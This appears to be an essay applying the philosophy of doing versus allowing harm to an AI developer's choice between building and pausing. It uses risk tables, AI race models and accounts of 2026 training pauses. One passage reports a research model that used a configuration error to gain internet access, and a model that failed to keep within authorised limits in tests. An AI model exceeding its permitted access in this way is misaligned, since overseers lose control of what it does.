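# Doing, allowing and intervening agency when comparing AI catastrophes

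## The choice and the terms it needs

A company that develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may believe that its technology could kill everyone. If it also believes that its competitors will carry on whatever it does, it must choose between building, which risks causing the catastrophe itself, and pausing, which risks letting a competitor cause one. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm. The developer's choice raises this question in a more complicated form, because neither catastrophe is certain and a pause would lead to harm only through other people's decisions.

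The choice was a practical one in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". By the end of November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A day later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international deal.

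### The example

A developer is a company or other body that trains AI systems at the edge of what is currently possible and decides as a single agent whether to train the next one. D is the developer facing the choice, and a rival is another developer, whose decisions D does not control. A catastrophe is an event in which an AI system brings about the death of everyone or nearly everyone. This narrow definition leaves out much that developers publicly worry about (Amodei's September essay also lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption), but it keeps the number of deaths equal in the two prospects, so that number cannot explain any difference between them.

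A unilateral pause is a decision by D to stop developing more capable systems for as long as the risk in question lasts, with no agreement that rivals will stop too. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 was for a coordinated pause, in which laboratories could verify that their rivals had really stopped or slowed, as Chan and O'Brien (2026) report in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. An account from Fudan University of a proposal for a collective pause gives the usual objection to stopping alone, which is that the laboratory falls behind technically and commercially without getting the safety it wanted. A unilateral pause also differs from a short delay, during which the developer still means to build. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model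 by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The figures are as follows. If D builds, there is a 10% chance that D's system causes a catastrophe and a 5% chance that a rival's does. If D pauses, there is a 20% chance that a rival's does. The catastrophes are equally bad, and at most one can happen. Because they exclude each other, the two risks of building simply add up to 15%. (If they were independent and could both happen, the chance of at least one would be 14.5%.)

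| | Catastrophe from D's system | Catastrophe from a rival's system | Total risk | Chance that D's system is the source, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D builds | 10% | 5% | 15% | 2 in 3 |
| D pauses | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

These numbers are stipulated rather than estimated. A real developer would need an argument that its decision to build lowers the rivals' risk from 20% to 5%.

Two advisers can accept every number in the table and still disagree about what D should do. One looks at the total risk and tells D to build, because the chance of catastrophe is then 15% rather than 20%, which means an average of five fewer catastrophes over a hundred such situations. The other looks at whose system would produce the catastrophe and tells D to pause, because D's system then produces none, whereas if D builds and a catastrophe follows, the odds are two to one that D's system produced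 it.

The total risks are set at 15% and 20%, rather than being equal, so that the choice depends on how much weight D gives to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could turn it towards five others. Turning it would save nobody on balance, and Kamm thinks it clear that the bystander must leave it alone. If building and pausing both carried a total risk of 20%, the same reasoning would favour pausing, and D would have little left to decide.

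### Doing, allowing and enabling

A person does harm when their conduct is part of the sequence of events that produces it, as when someone pushes a man's head under water and he drowns. A person allows harm when they fail to prevent a harm that they could have prevented and did not produce, as when someone stands by while a man who cannot swim drowns. The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm.

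The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* advise against saying that the one who pushes causes the death and the onlooker does not, because allowing is also a way of causing. When houseplants die because their owner failed to water them, most current theories of causation count that failure among the causes. Doing and allowing must therefore differ in how the conduct is relevant to the harm, and there are several competing theories of that difference. The same notes report an argument by Sarah McGrath that some behaviour both does and allows harm. The doctrine does not treat such behaviour as leniently as merely allowing harm, so for its purposes "allowing" always means merely allowing.

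Enabling harm means contributing to it by removing a barrier or supplying a means, without producing the harm oneself. Someone who kicks away a rock that would have stopped a runaway cart enables the crash, and someone who lends a ladder to a burglar enables the burglary. Philosophers disagree about whether enabling is a kind of doing, a kind of allowing or a separate category. The disagreement matters for D because a pause might remove something that had been holding rivals back, in which case D would have done more than stand by.

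Unlike the cart case, the ladder case involves an intervening agent, a person or body whose own free choice comes between someone's conduct and the harm that follows. The burglar is one, and so are the rivals in the example. All of the 20% risk if D pauses depends on the rivals' own decisions, and so does the 5% that remains if D builds.

### Constraints and rankings

A constraint is a moral rule that forbids a kind of act even when the act would have the best consequences. Most people accept a constraint against theft, under which it is wrong to take a stranger's wallet and give the money to charity, even if the charity would put it to better use. McNaughton and Rawling note in *Deontological ethics* (2011) that some philosophers think constraints are absolute, while others think they can be broken, especially when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. Threshold deontology is the view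 that constraints hold only until enough is at stake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes familiar accounts on which nobody may break a constraint to reduce the number of times that others break it. A constraint against killing, for example, does not permit one killing to prevent five. If such a constraint covers building, D cannot answer it merely by pointing out that rivals would otherwise be more likely to do the same.

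Rankings work differently, because they compare outcomes and do not forbid acts. An agent-neutral ranking orders outcomes in the same way for everyone, whoever brings them about. An agent-relative ranking may order them differently from agent to agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the underlying idea with a telephone call. Suppose I have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. The general principle behind my reason could take either of two forms:

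- For any person *p* and act *A*, if *A* will make someone happy, *p* has reason to do *A*.
- For any person *p* and act *A*, if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to do *A*.

Under the first principle, I would have just as much reason to phone a stranger if the call would please them as much. That reason is agent-neutral because its condition does not mention the person who has the reason. The second principle does mention that person, so the reason it gives is agent-relative, and you and I have different people to phone. Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms, wrote that an agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different agents different aims.

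If D ranks outcomes agent-neutrally, it treats a catastrophe from its own system and one from a rival's as equally bad, and only the total risk matters. If D ranks them agent-relatively, it may rank the catastrophe it causes as worse than the one a rival causes, while a rival reasoning the same way ranks them in the opposite order. Either an agent-relative ranking or a constraint can lead D to pause. With the ranking, D still adds up risks, giving extra weight to its own catastrophe, so it will build if doing so reduces the total risk enough. If D instead takes itself to be under an absolute constraint, it will not build, however much building would reduce the total risk.

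### Other distinctions that look similar

Whether someone does harm or allows it does not depend on whether they intend it. A driver who unknowingly runs someone over has killed that person unintentionally, while a man who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune has intentionally allowed a death. D foresees a catastrophe as a possible result of building, and perhaps of pausing, but it intends neither. So the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than merely foreseen harm, does not by itself distinguish the two options.

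The distinction between acts and omissions doesn't settle what counts as doing or allowing either. In Philippa Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up, which seems to be doing something by omission. In Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor phones his attorney to cancel a payment and a child starves, which seems to be allowing by an act. Philosophers dispute both cases, but they are a reason not to assume that pausing must be allowing because D would be doing nothing. D has to cancel training runs and reassign staff in order to pause, and it may leave out a safety test when it builds.

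A third confusion is between doing harm and making it certain. An act with only a 10% chance of causing harm can still count as doing harm if the harm results. A poisoner who puts small doses into her victim's meals has killed him if he dies of them, even if there was a 20% chance that he would survive. Conversely, the only person able to water a plant guarantees its death by leaving it dry, yet merely allows it to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing, from which both cases come, treats the difference between making certain and making probable as morally significant in its own right. A low probability may therefore make building easier for D to justify, but it cannot turn building from doing into allowing. At the moment of choice, D has not yet done the harm and is deciding whether to risk doing it.

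The difficulty of avoiding a harm is also a poor guide to whether someone does it or allows it. Throwing a life preserver is easy, yet failing to throw one is allowing harm. A driver whose brakes have failed may have to cling to a tree to keep her car from hitting a pedestrian, yet hitting him would be doing harm. OpenAI, another leading developer, paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 at what it described as a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A sacrifice like that affects how much one may ask of a developer, but not whether building would be doing harm.

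Finally, "doing" cannot just mean "behaving badly". If it did, the doctrine of doing and allowing would be true by definition and therefore uninformative. That meaning would also misclassify clear cases, since killing in self-defence can be acceptable and parents who let their children starve behave appallingly.

### Which is worse, what is permissible, who is to blame

People who argue about a developer's choice often confuse three questions that can have different answers: which outcome is worse, which act is permissible, and who deserves blame afterwards.

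The first two differ in the standard case of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Five deaths are worse than one, but most people think the surgeon may not kill the patient. In D's case the catastrophes are equally bad, so a 15% risk is a better prospect than a 20% risk on an agent-neutral ranking. That ranking doesn't settle whether D may take the better prospect by building.

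The difference between permissibility and blame is less visible, and a well-known argument against the doctrine of doing and allowing depends on it. James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones arrives with the same plan, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kamm doubts even the premise that Jones is no better than Smith. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life.

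Warren Quinn's reply concedes more to Rachels and is more useful here. Quinn took the doctrine to be about how much justification an act needs, not how bad an unjustified act is. He compares this with privacy. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but when they break in without justification, their conduct is if anything worse. On Quinn's view, blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily other considerations can override the right that was violated. Smith and Jones both acted without any justification, so they can be equally blameworthy even if killing generally needs a stronger justification than letting die.

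The same separation applies to D. A developer that built after an honest estimate of both risks might have acted permissibly and still have caused the catastrophe. One that skewed its estimates because it wanted the revenue would deserve blame even if nothing went wrong. Pausing can be blameworthy too, for instance if D paused only to protect its reputation and believed that pausing made everyone less safe. "Blameworthy" here means deserving blame, whether or not anyone survives a catastrophe to assign it.

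### The order of the judgement

D has to classify its options before it ranks them, because a ranking that gives extra weight to the harm D does is of no use until D knows which harm that is. The steps run in this order:

1. Estimate the risk of catastrophe if D builds and if it pauses, keeping D's own system apart from the rivals'.
2. Decide whether building counts as doing harm.
3. Decide whether pausing merely allows harm or also removes a barrier to it.
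4. Weigh the fact that a rival's free choice stands between D's pause and any catastrophe that follows.
5. Divide responsibility among developers, any of which could cause the catastrophe.
6. Choose an agent-neutral or an agent-relative ranking of the outcomes.
7. Work out how a rule against doing harm applies when the harm is only probable.
8. Decide whether D may count its own nation or company for more than others.
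9. Check the result against what experiments have found about bias in judgements of this kind.

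## Estimating the risk of building and of pausing

D has to distinguish the risk from its own system, the total risk from all developers, and marginal risk. In the example's table, D's own-system risk is 10% if it builds and zero if it pauses, while the total risk is 15% if it builds and 20% if it pauses. Marginal risk is the difference that D's choice makes to the total, so the marginal risk of building is minus 5 percentage points. A developer whose safety policy considered only marginal risk would report the 5-point reduction and leave out the 10% risk from its own system.

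The two figures also need different evidence. D can investigate its own-system risk by testing its models and its security, and it can reduce that risk without anyone's cooperation. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers do. If D halved its own risk to 5%, the total risk of building would fall to 10%. To estimate marginal risk, D has to forecast how other companies would behave if it stopped. If D builds, it will never find out whether that forecast was right.

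### Where the 20% comes from

D might reach the 20% by multiplying the chance that rivals keep building if it pauses by the chance of a catastrophe if they do. An 80% chance that they keep building and a 25% chance of catastrophe give 20%, and so do 100% and 20%. Whether rivals keep building depends on their money, their governments and how they interpret D's pause, while the danger if they do depends on their safeguards and how long they spend testing.

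D's exit could make its rivals either more or less dangerous. They might hire D's staff, win its customers and speed up, or they might spend longer on testing because they have one fewer competitor close behind them. Amodei describes both kinds of effect from Anthropic's side. He says other companies became much more interested in a responsible practice after a few job candidates told them that the practice was why they chose Anthropic. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better for a company in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. If D's position is similar, its exit would remove a good influence on rivals and some of the pressure on them to hurry. Amodei's evidence for the good influence is his own account of recruitment, which is hard to convert into percentage points.

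In the example, building is safer than pausing only if it cuts the rivals' risk by more than half. The rivals would pose a 20% risk if D paused. If D builds, the total risk is D's own 10% plus whatever the rivals add, so the rivals must add less than 10%.

Very little of that reduction comes from the assumption that only one catastrophe can happen. Suppose that D had no influence on its rivals, and that their systems would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time unless D's had already done so. D's system would cause a catastrophe first in 10% of cases. The rivals' systems would cause one in 20% of the remaining 90%, which is 18% of all cases, so the total risk of building would be 28%. To bring the 18% down to the 5% in the example, D would have to make its rivals more careful, slow them down or protect people from their systems.

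### If a pause leads others to pause

Suppose the 20% is the risk if D's pause persuades nobody, and *r* is the chance that the pause leads every rival to stop. If a general stop removes the risk entirely, pausing carries a total risk of 20(1 − *r*)%. Building carries 15%, so the total risks are equal when *r* is 25%. If *r* is higher, pausing has the lower total risk.

A general stop would probably leave some risk, because a developer might cheat or the danger might return when work resumed. If 4% remained, the risk from pausing would be 20(1 − *r*) + 4*r*, or 20 − 16*r*, percent, and the break-even value of *r* would rise to 31.25%.

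| Chance *r* that D's pause stops everyone | Total risk of pausing if a general stop leaves no risk | Total risk of pausing if a general stop leaves 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% | 18.4% |
| 25% | 15% | 16% |
| 31.25% | 13.75% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 12% |

The calculation assumes that either all rivals stop or none do. If only half the rivals stopped, the risk might fall by much less than half, since one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

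### Models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016, and argued that competition pushes states or companies to give up safety for speed. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) cites their work and reaches the bleaker conclusion that making the possible catastrophe worse does not deter the competitors.

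Tan considers two identical competitors, each deciding whether to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task a human can. Let *V* be the value of a safe system, *π* the chance that the system is safe, *C* the cost of a catastrophe to each competitor, *I* the leader's investment and *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The payoffs are:

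- for the leader, (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*C* − *I*
- for the follower, *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*C*

A competitor would rather lead than follow when the first expression is larger than the second. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*C*, appears in both and cancels, so each competitor will try to go first once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *C* is. But deployment has positive expected value for the leader only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*C*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which rises with *C*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In it, each competitor rushes to deploy a system whose expected value to itself is negative.

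Suppose the winner takes everything, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, the investment is 9 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000. The competitors race once the prize is worth more than 10, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 121. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 2,000 instead, the prize must be worth more than about 232 for deploying to have a positive expected value, but the competitors still race once it is worth more than 10.

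The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that the follower has the same chance of catastrophe as the leader, as though a competitor that waits will see its rival deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. D has no reason to accept this assumption. In D's terms, it sets both the marginal risk of building and *r* to zero. Because the model assumes that restraint achieves nothing, it can't be evidence for that claim.

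Tan also considers a competitor that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Going first then has an extra benefit of *C*(*π*self − *π*rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If we use the example's totals for the two chances of safety, they are 85% if D goes first and 80% if it doesn't, so the premium is 5% of *C*. When *C* is the death of nearly everyone, that is far more than any profit, so in this version the catastrophe's size does matter, and it pushes D towards building. If building carried a total risk of 25%, the premium would be minus 5% of *C* and would push D against building. The result therefore depends heavily on whether D is right to think itself the safer developer, and its rivals may think the same of themselves.

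A 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon gives a more hopeful result. In Tan's summary, they find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with its makers') exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. The RAND model covers a choice made before the race has begun, when each side can still decide to cooperate, whereas Tan assumes that the rival accelerates. So the disagreement is largely about whether one side's restraint can affect the other's conduct, which neither model measures. Tan suggests changing this by guaranteeing the runner-up a share of the prize. With an equal split, nobody gains by going first. Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

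### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They write mainly about states, but they think their arguments also defeat the moral case for racing. They begin with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them. A state that races alone gets 4 and the one that holds back gets 0. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both race.

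They then lower two of the payoffs. If both sides race, the payoff falls from 2 to 1, because racing leaves less time to prevent several kinds of catastrophe. Making AI systems do what their designers intend would not stop a malicious owner from misusing them, or a frightened state from starting a war before its enemy's system was ready. Laws and treaties take time. Safety tests also help little if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain lasting dominance. A rival only slightly behind could still defend itself, and it might steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre.

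Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy on the revised numbers. That is correct only if a dominant strategy must do strictly better in every case. Racing now ties with holding back when the other side holds back (3 against 3), but it still does better when the other side races (1 against 0), so a state that could not influence its opponent would never do worse by racing.

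Their case therefore works only if restraint has some influence on the other side. If the other side will certainly race when you do, racing gets you 1, while holding back gets you 3 multiplied by the chance that the other side also holds back. Holding back is then better if that chance is above one in three. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so the one-in-three threshold is only illustrative.

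Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves raise the best reply to their argument. If a state's rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger exists whatever the state does, and joining the race adds only a little to it while making the rival less likely to end up dominating that state. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race. They answer that no rival is certain to race, that racing persuades others that they must race too, and that a state that holds back can still negotiate or deter.

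This answer works less well for a company, which cannot sign treaties or impose sanctions. They also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing low government investment and the movement of staff between laboratories. By November 2026 Amodei was describing competition among American developers as a race, so D can't rely on that point. But part of the reply is irrelevant to the example, because D is comparing chances that nearly everyone dies, and a rival's dominance matters to that comparison only if it changes those chances. The rest of the reply is the claim that *r* is small.

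### What happened when developers paused in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026). At the end of that month Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, under which drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement.

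The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

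Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's pause, and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Anthropic's restraint was partial too. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and in the autumn it postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), published on 3 December, reported that smaller-scale research was continuing and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.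 But a joint slowdown might count as illegal collusion between competitors, according to the article's Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. So in early December two leading developers were calling for a slower pace, but neither had paused in the sense D is considering.

The releases are poor evidence that *r* is close to zero, even though no rival is known to have stopped because OpenAI did. Developers finish most of the training well before a release, so Anthropic can hardly have produced Opus 5.5 in response to a pause that had begun two days earlier. D would need to know whether rivals changed their training plans, which outsiders rarely see. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date of its pretraining run and the postponement. It still accepts that the schedule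 changed, because Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

The August slowdown is weak evidence that caution spreads between companies. Both companies had recently had incidents with their own AI agents, so each had a reason to slow down regardless of what the other did.

The pauses were also too short to force anyone to make a decision. A company that expects OpenAI back within a fortnight has no reason to reconsider its whole strategy, and OpenAI's September pause had ended three weeks before OpenAI announced that training had resumed. Anthropic's delay stopped only one stage of work. Lifland reports a median estimate from his group's model that this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, and he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A pause lasting years would move customers, staff and investment to rivals,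 and might also lead governments to intervene. The 2026 pauses tested neither effect, and D cannot tell from them with any confidence whether *r* is above or below 25%.

### How the forecast can make itself true

D's estimate of what its rivals will do depends partly on what it thinks they expect D to do. In a simpler case, D has one rival, both want only to keep the total risk low, and they must choose at the same time. The risk is 15% if both build, 20% if only one does and zero if neither does. If *q* is the chance that the rival builds, the risk is 15*q* + 20(1 − *q*) percent if D builds and 20*q* percent if D pauses. Building is safer for D only if *q* is above 80%, and the same is true for the rival given its estimate of the chance that D builds.

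If each is 90% sure that the other will build, both build, both predictions come true, and they run a 15% risk of catastrophe. If each had thought the chance was 50%, both would have paused and there would have been no risk, even though the technology is the same in both cases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of this possibility when they say that racing could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

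The evidence that the developers then collect is misleading. D sees its rival building and concludes that the rival would have built no matter what D did. But D has only seen how the rival behaves when D also builds, and *r* is about how the rival behaves when D stops. D could therefore watch the race for years and know no more about *r* than it did at the start.

If D could pause first and let the rival see it, the rival in this simple case would face a 20% risk from building and none from pausing, so it would stop. Real rivals also want revenue, may trust their own safeguards more than D does, and may doubt that D has stopped. Part of the forecast may therefore be true whatever anyone expects, since a developer or state that is determined to build will do so even if D expects it to pause.

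Lifland's proposal would test the question at the level of states. He wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume development only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Such a test gives up less than an unconditional pause because the side that pauses can start again, but only while it still has a lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay in which he says this lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

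## Deciding whether building counts as doing harm

In the example, D lowers the total risk by building but accepts a 10% chance that its own system causes the catastrophe. The doctrine of doing and allowing counts against this trade only if D would be doing the harm its system causes. Suppose D trains and deploys a system that then does something D never intended and kills nearly everyone. Philippa Foot, Warren Quinn, Jonathan Bennett and Fiona Woollard have each proposed a test for distinguishing doing from allowing. They developed their tests using cases of poisonings, boulders and runaway vehicles, so the conclusions about D here apply their tests but are not their own.

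### Starting a fatal sequence

Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, begins with coroners, whose verdicts name the sequence of events that someone died of, such as a poisoning. Whether a person does the harm or allows it depends on how they are related to that sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds four possible relations in her work:

- Initiating a sequence, or setting it going, is doing harm.
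- Sustaining a sequence that would otherwise have stopped is also doing harm.
- Enabling a sequence, by removing a barrier that would have stopped it, is allowing harm.
- Forbearing to prevent a sequence that one could have stopped is allowing harm too.

D initiates the sequence because it begins with the system D trained. If the system needs D's electricity and maintenance to keep running, D also sustains the sequence.

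Foot gives an example close to D's situation. A manufacturer could make a substance that would save many lives, but the process would expose one person to deadly fumes. Foot thinks it would be wrong to go ahead, even though the death would be only a side effect. D doesn't want anyone to die either, and may hope that its system will save lives, but on Foot's view D would still have originated the deaths.

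Foot's test is harder to apply when a sequence of events is harmful only because of special circumstances. For example, a system might become deadly only because a customer connected it to a power grid. Foot accepts that some complicated cases may have no definite answer, since our moral judgements about them are uncertain too.

Quinn objected that a person can allow a death even if no fatal sequence was already under way. In his example, a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. It seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger, yet the man only allows the death. Woollard replies in her overview of the debate, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, that the sequence must be independent of the agent's behaviour but need not have started earlier. She adds that Foot never explained what makes a sequence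 independent. This omission matters little for building, since a sequence that starts with D's own system isn't independent of D in any ordinary sense.

### Omitted tests and systems left running

D might say that the disaster happened because it failed to do something, such as run a safety test that would have revealed the fault. Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) offers a way to assess this excuse. On his account, people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow harm when their most direct contribution is an inaction. One contribution is more direct than a second if the second explains the harm only by explaining the first.

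Woollard's overview illustrates the idea with a rescuer who is driving two injured men to hospital and passes a third man in the path of a boulder. The driving helps explain the third man's death only because it explains why the rescuer didn't stop. Failing to stop is therefore the more direct contribution, so the rescuer allows the death. In D's case, however, the missing test helps explain the deaths only because it explains why D deployed a faulty system. Deployment is the more direct contribution, and it is an action, so D does harm.

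The answer is less obvious if D notices warning signs after deployment and leaves the system on. Quinn imagines a passenger on a train heading towards five people who need rescue. The passenger sees a man on the track and could stop the train, but lets it continue in order to reach the five. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the man, because the passenger controls the train and wants it to keep going. Quinn would not call it killing if the passenger had let the train run for some other reason and would not have minded somebody else stopping it. A developer that leaves a suspect system on in order to stay ahead of rivals resembles the passenger who wants the train to keep going.

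In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), a paper on driverless cars, Woollard doubts that control and intention determine whether someone does harm or allows it. Someone who lets a log roll into an enemy, wanting him hurt, still only allows the injury. A driver who is too frightened to swerve as her car skids into a pedestrian intends nothing, but she does harm, because we treat the car almost as part of her body. Nobody yet has that close a relation to an autonomous machine. Woollard thinks the classification will depend partly on how much control people keep over such machines and on conventions that don't exist yet, but she rejects the idea that rules against doing harm don't apply to them. This uncertainty affects whether everything D's system does counts as something D does. It matters less for training and deploying the system, which are D's own actions however the system's behavior is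 classified.

A developer whose dangerous system is already running is in a similar position to a poisoner who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. If she keeps quiet, she allows her earlier act to kill him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna's cases suggest that keeping quiet here is neither ordinary doing nor ordinary allowing. She must warn her one victim even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. By the same reasoning, the developer has a stronger duty to shut down its own dangerous system than to stop a rival's.

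### Counting the alternatives

In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) wanted a distinction without moral assumptions, so that one could then ask whether it mattered morally. He separates what happens because a person did something from what happens because the person didn't do something. In his example, a vehicle goes over a cliff because of something John did if he pushes it or kicks away a rock that would have stopped it, and because of something he didn't do if he fails to put a rock in its way. To classify a case, Bennett looks for the weakest fact about the person's conduct that, together with the circumstances, guarantees the result.

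In his later work, a person's relevance to a harm is positive if most of the ways they could have behaved would not have led to it, and negative otherwise. Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, because almost anything else they might have done would have spared it. Someone who fails to move a slug out of a car's path is negatively relevant, because most of the other things they might have done would not have saved it either.

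D is positively relevant to deaths from its own system. Training an advanced model takes many specific decisions about chips, data, staff and release, and D would not have built the model if it had used its resources in almost any other way. There is no agreed way to count the alternatives open to a company, but any reasonable count gives this result.

The test does badly in some other cases, including that of a killer with a replacement waiting. Quinn also describes a case in which Bill will die in an explosion if dust settles on an electric circuit, and the dust will settle only if Henry stays completely still. Any movement would save Bill, so Henry's relevance is positive if he keeps still, although he seems merely to let Bill die. Bennett replied that staying still can be a way of doing harm, as when someone sitting on another person's chest suffocates her by not moving. Even if he is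 right about that example, he still has to explain why the usual judgment that Henry merely lets Bill die is mistaken.

### Tracing the chain of facts

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to say what makes someone's behaviour part of a sequence in Foot's sense. In her example, a boulder kills Victor. If Bob pushed the boulder, the push is part of the sequence. If the boulder was already rolling and Bob didn't drive his car into its path, the absence of his car is only a background condition.

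Woollard calls a fact substantial if it is the kind of fact that can be part of a sequence. Positive facts, which state that something is the case, are substantial. Negative facts are normally background conditions, but become substantial for a particular harm in certain circumstances, for instance when a missing barrier belonged to the victim. A person does harm when a fact about their behaviour meets two conditions:

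- It is substantial, at least in relation to that harm.
- It doesn't contribute to the harm solely through another fact that is not substantial.

If D's system released a lethal virus, D would have done harm, because every link in the chain would be a positive fact: D trained and deployed the system, the system released the virus, and the virus killed people. If the system instead shut down water supplies, people would die because there was no water, which is a negative fact. Woollard can still classify this as doing harm if the water belonged to the victims. In her 2015 book, she adds that a negative fact is substantial if it contradicts something people normally take for granted, such as the presence of air in a room.

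Blair (2015), reviewing Woollard's *Doing and Allowing Harm*, objects to making the answer depend on expectations. In a long war, people might come to expect bombs that remove the oxygen from the air, but whoever detonated one would still kill people. Even a stabbing kills through a negative fact, the absence of blood flow to the brain. In the same way, whether D kills people by cutting off their water can't depend on how often their water fails. Blair regards the bombing and the stabbing as clear cases of doing harm. He objects to Woollard's explanation of such cases, which gives D no reason to think that it merely allows the deaths.

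### When someone else builds or runs the system

The tests give the same result when D itself builds and deploys the system, but different results when D publishes a method and a rival uses it to build the system that kills people.

| Test | D deploys the fatal system | A rival builds it with D's published method |
|---|---|---|
| Foot | Doing: D initiates the sequence | Probably allowing: D removes an obstacle to the rival's project |
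| Quinn | Doing: D's most direct contribution is deployment | Doing: D's most direct contribution is publication |
| Bennett | Positive: most alternatives avoid the harm | Positive, if most alternatives would have left the rival without the method |
| Woollard | Doing: a chain of substantial facts leads from D to the deaths | Unsettled: the chain may run wholly through the rival's will |

Woollard's entry is unsettled because her definition has a further condition. She notes that we don't usually say someone has done or allowed a harm if the sequence ran wholly through another person's independent will, but she leaves open how much this matters morally. Another person's involvement doesn't always make that much difference. Foot thinks having someone killed is morally the same as killing, though it isn't strictly killing. Bennett puts hiring or forcing someone to kill on the positive side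 of his line, and postpones the question whether it is as bad as killing in person.

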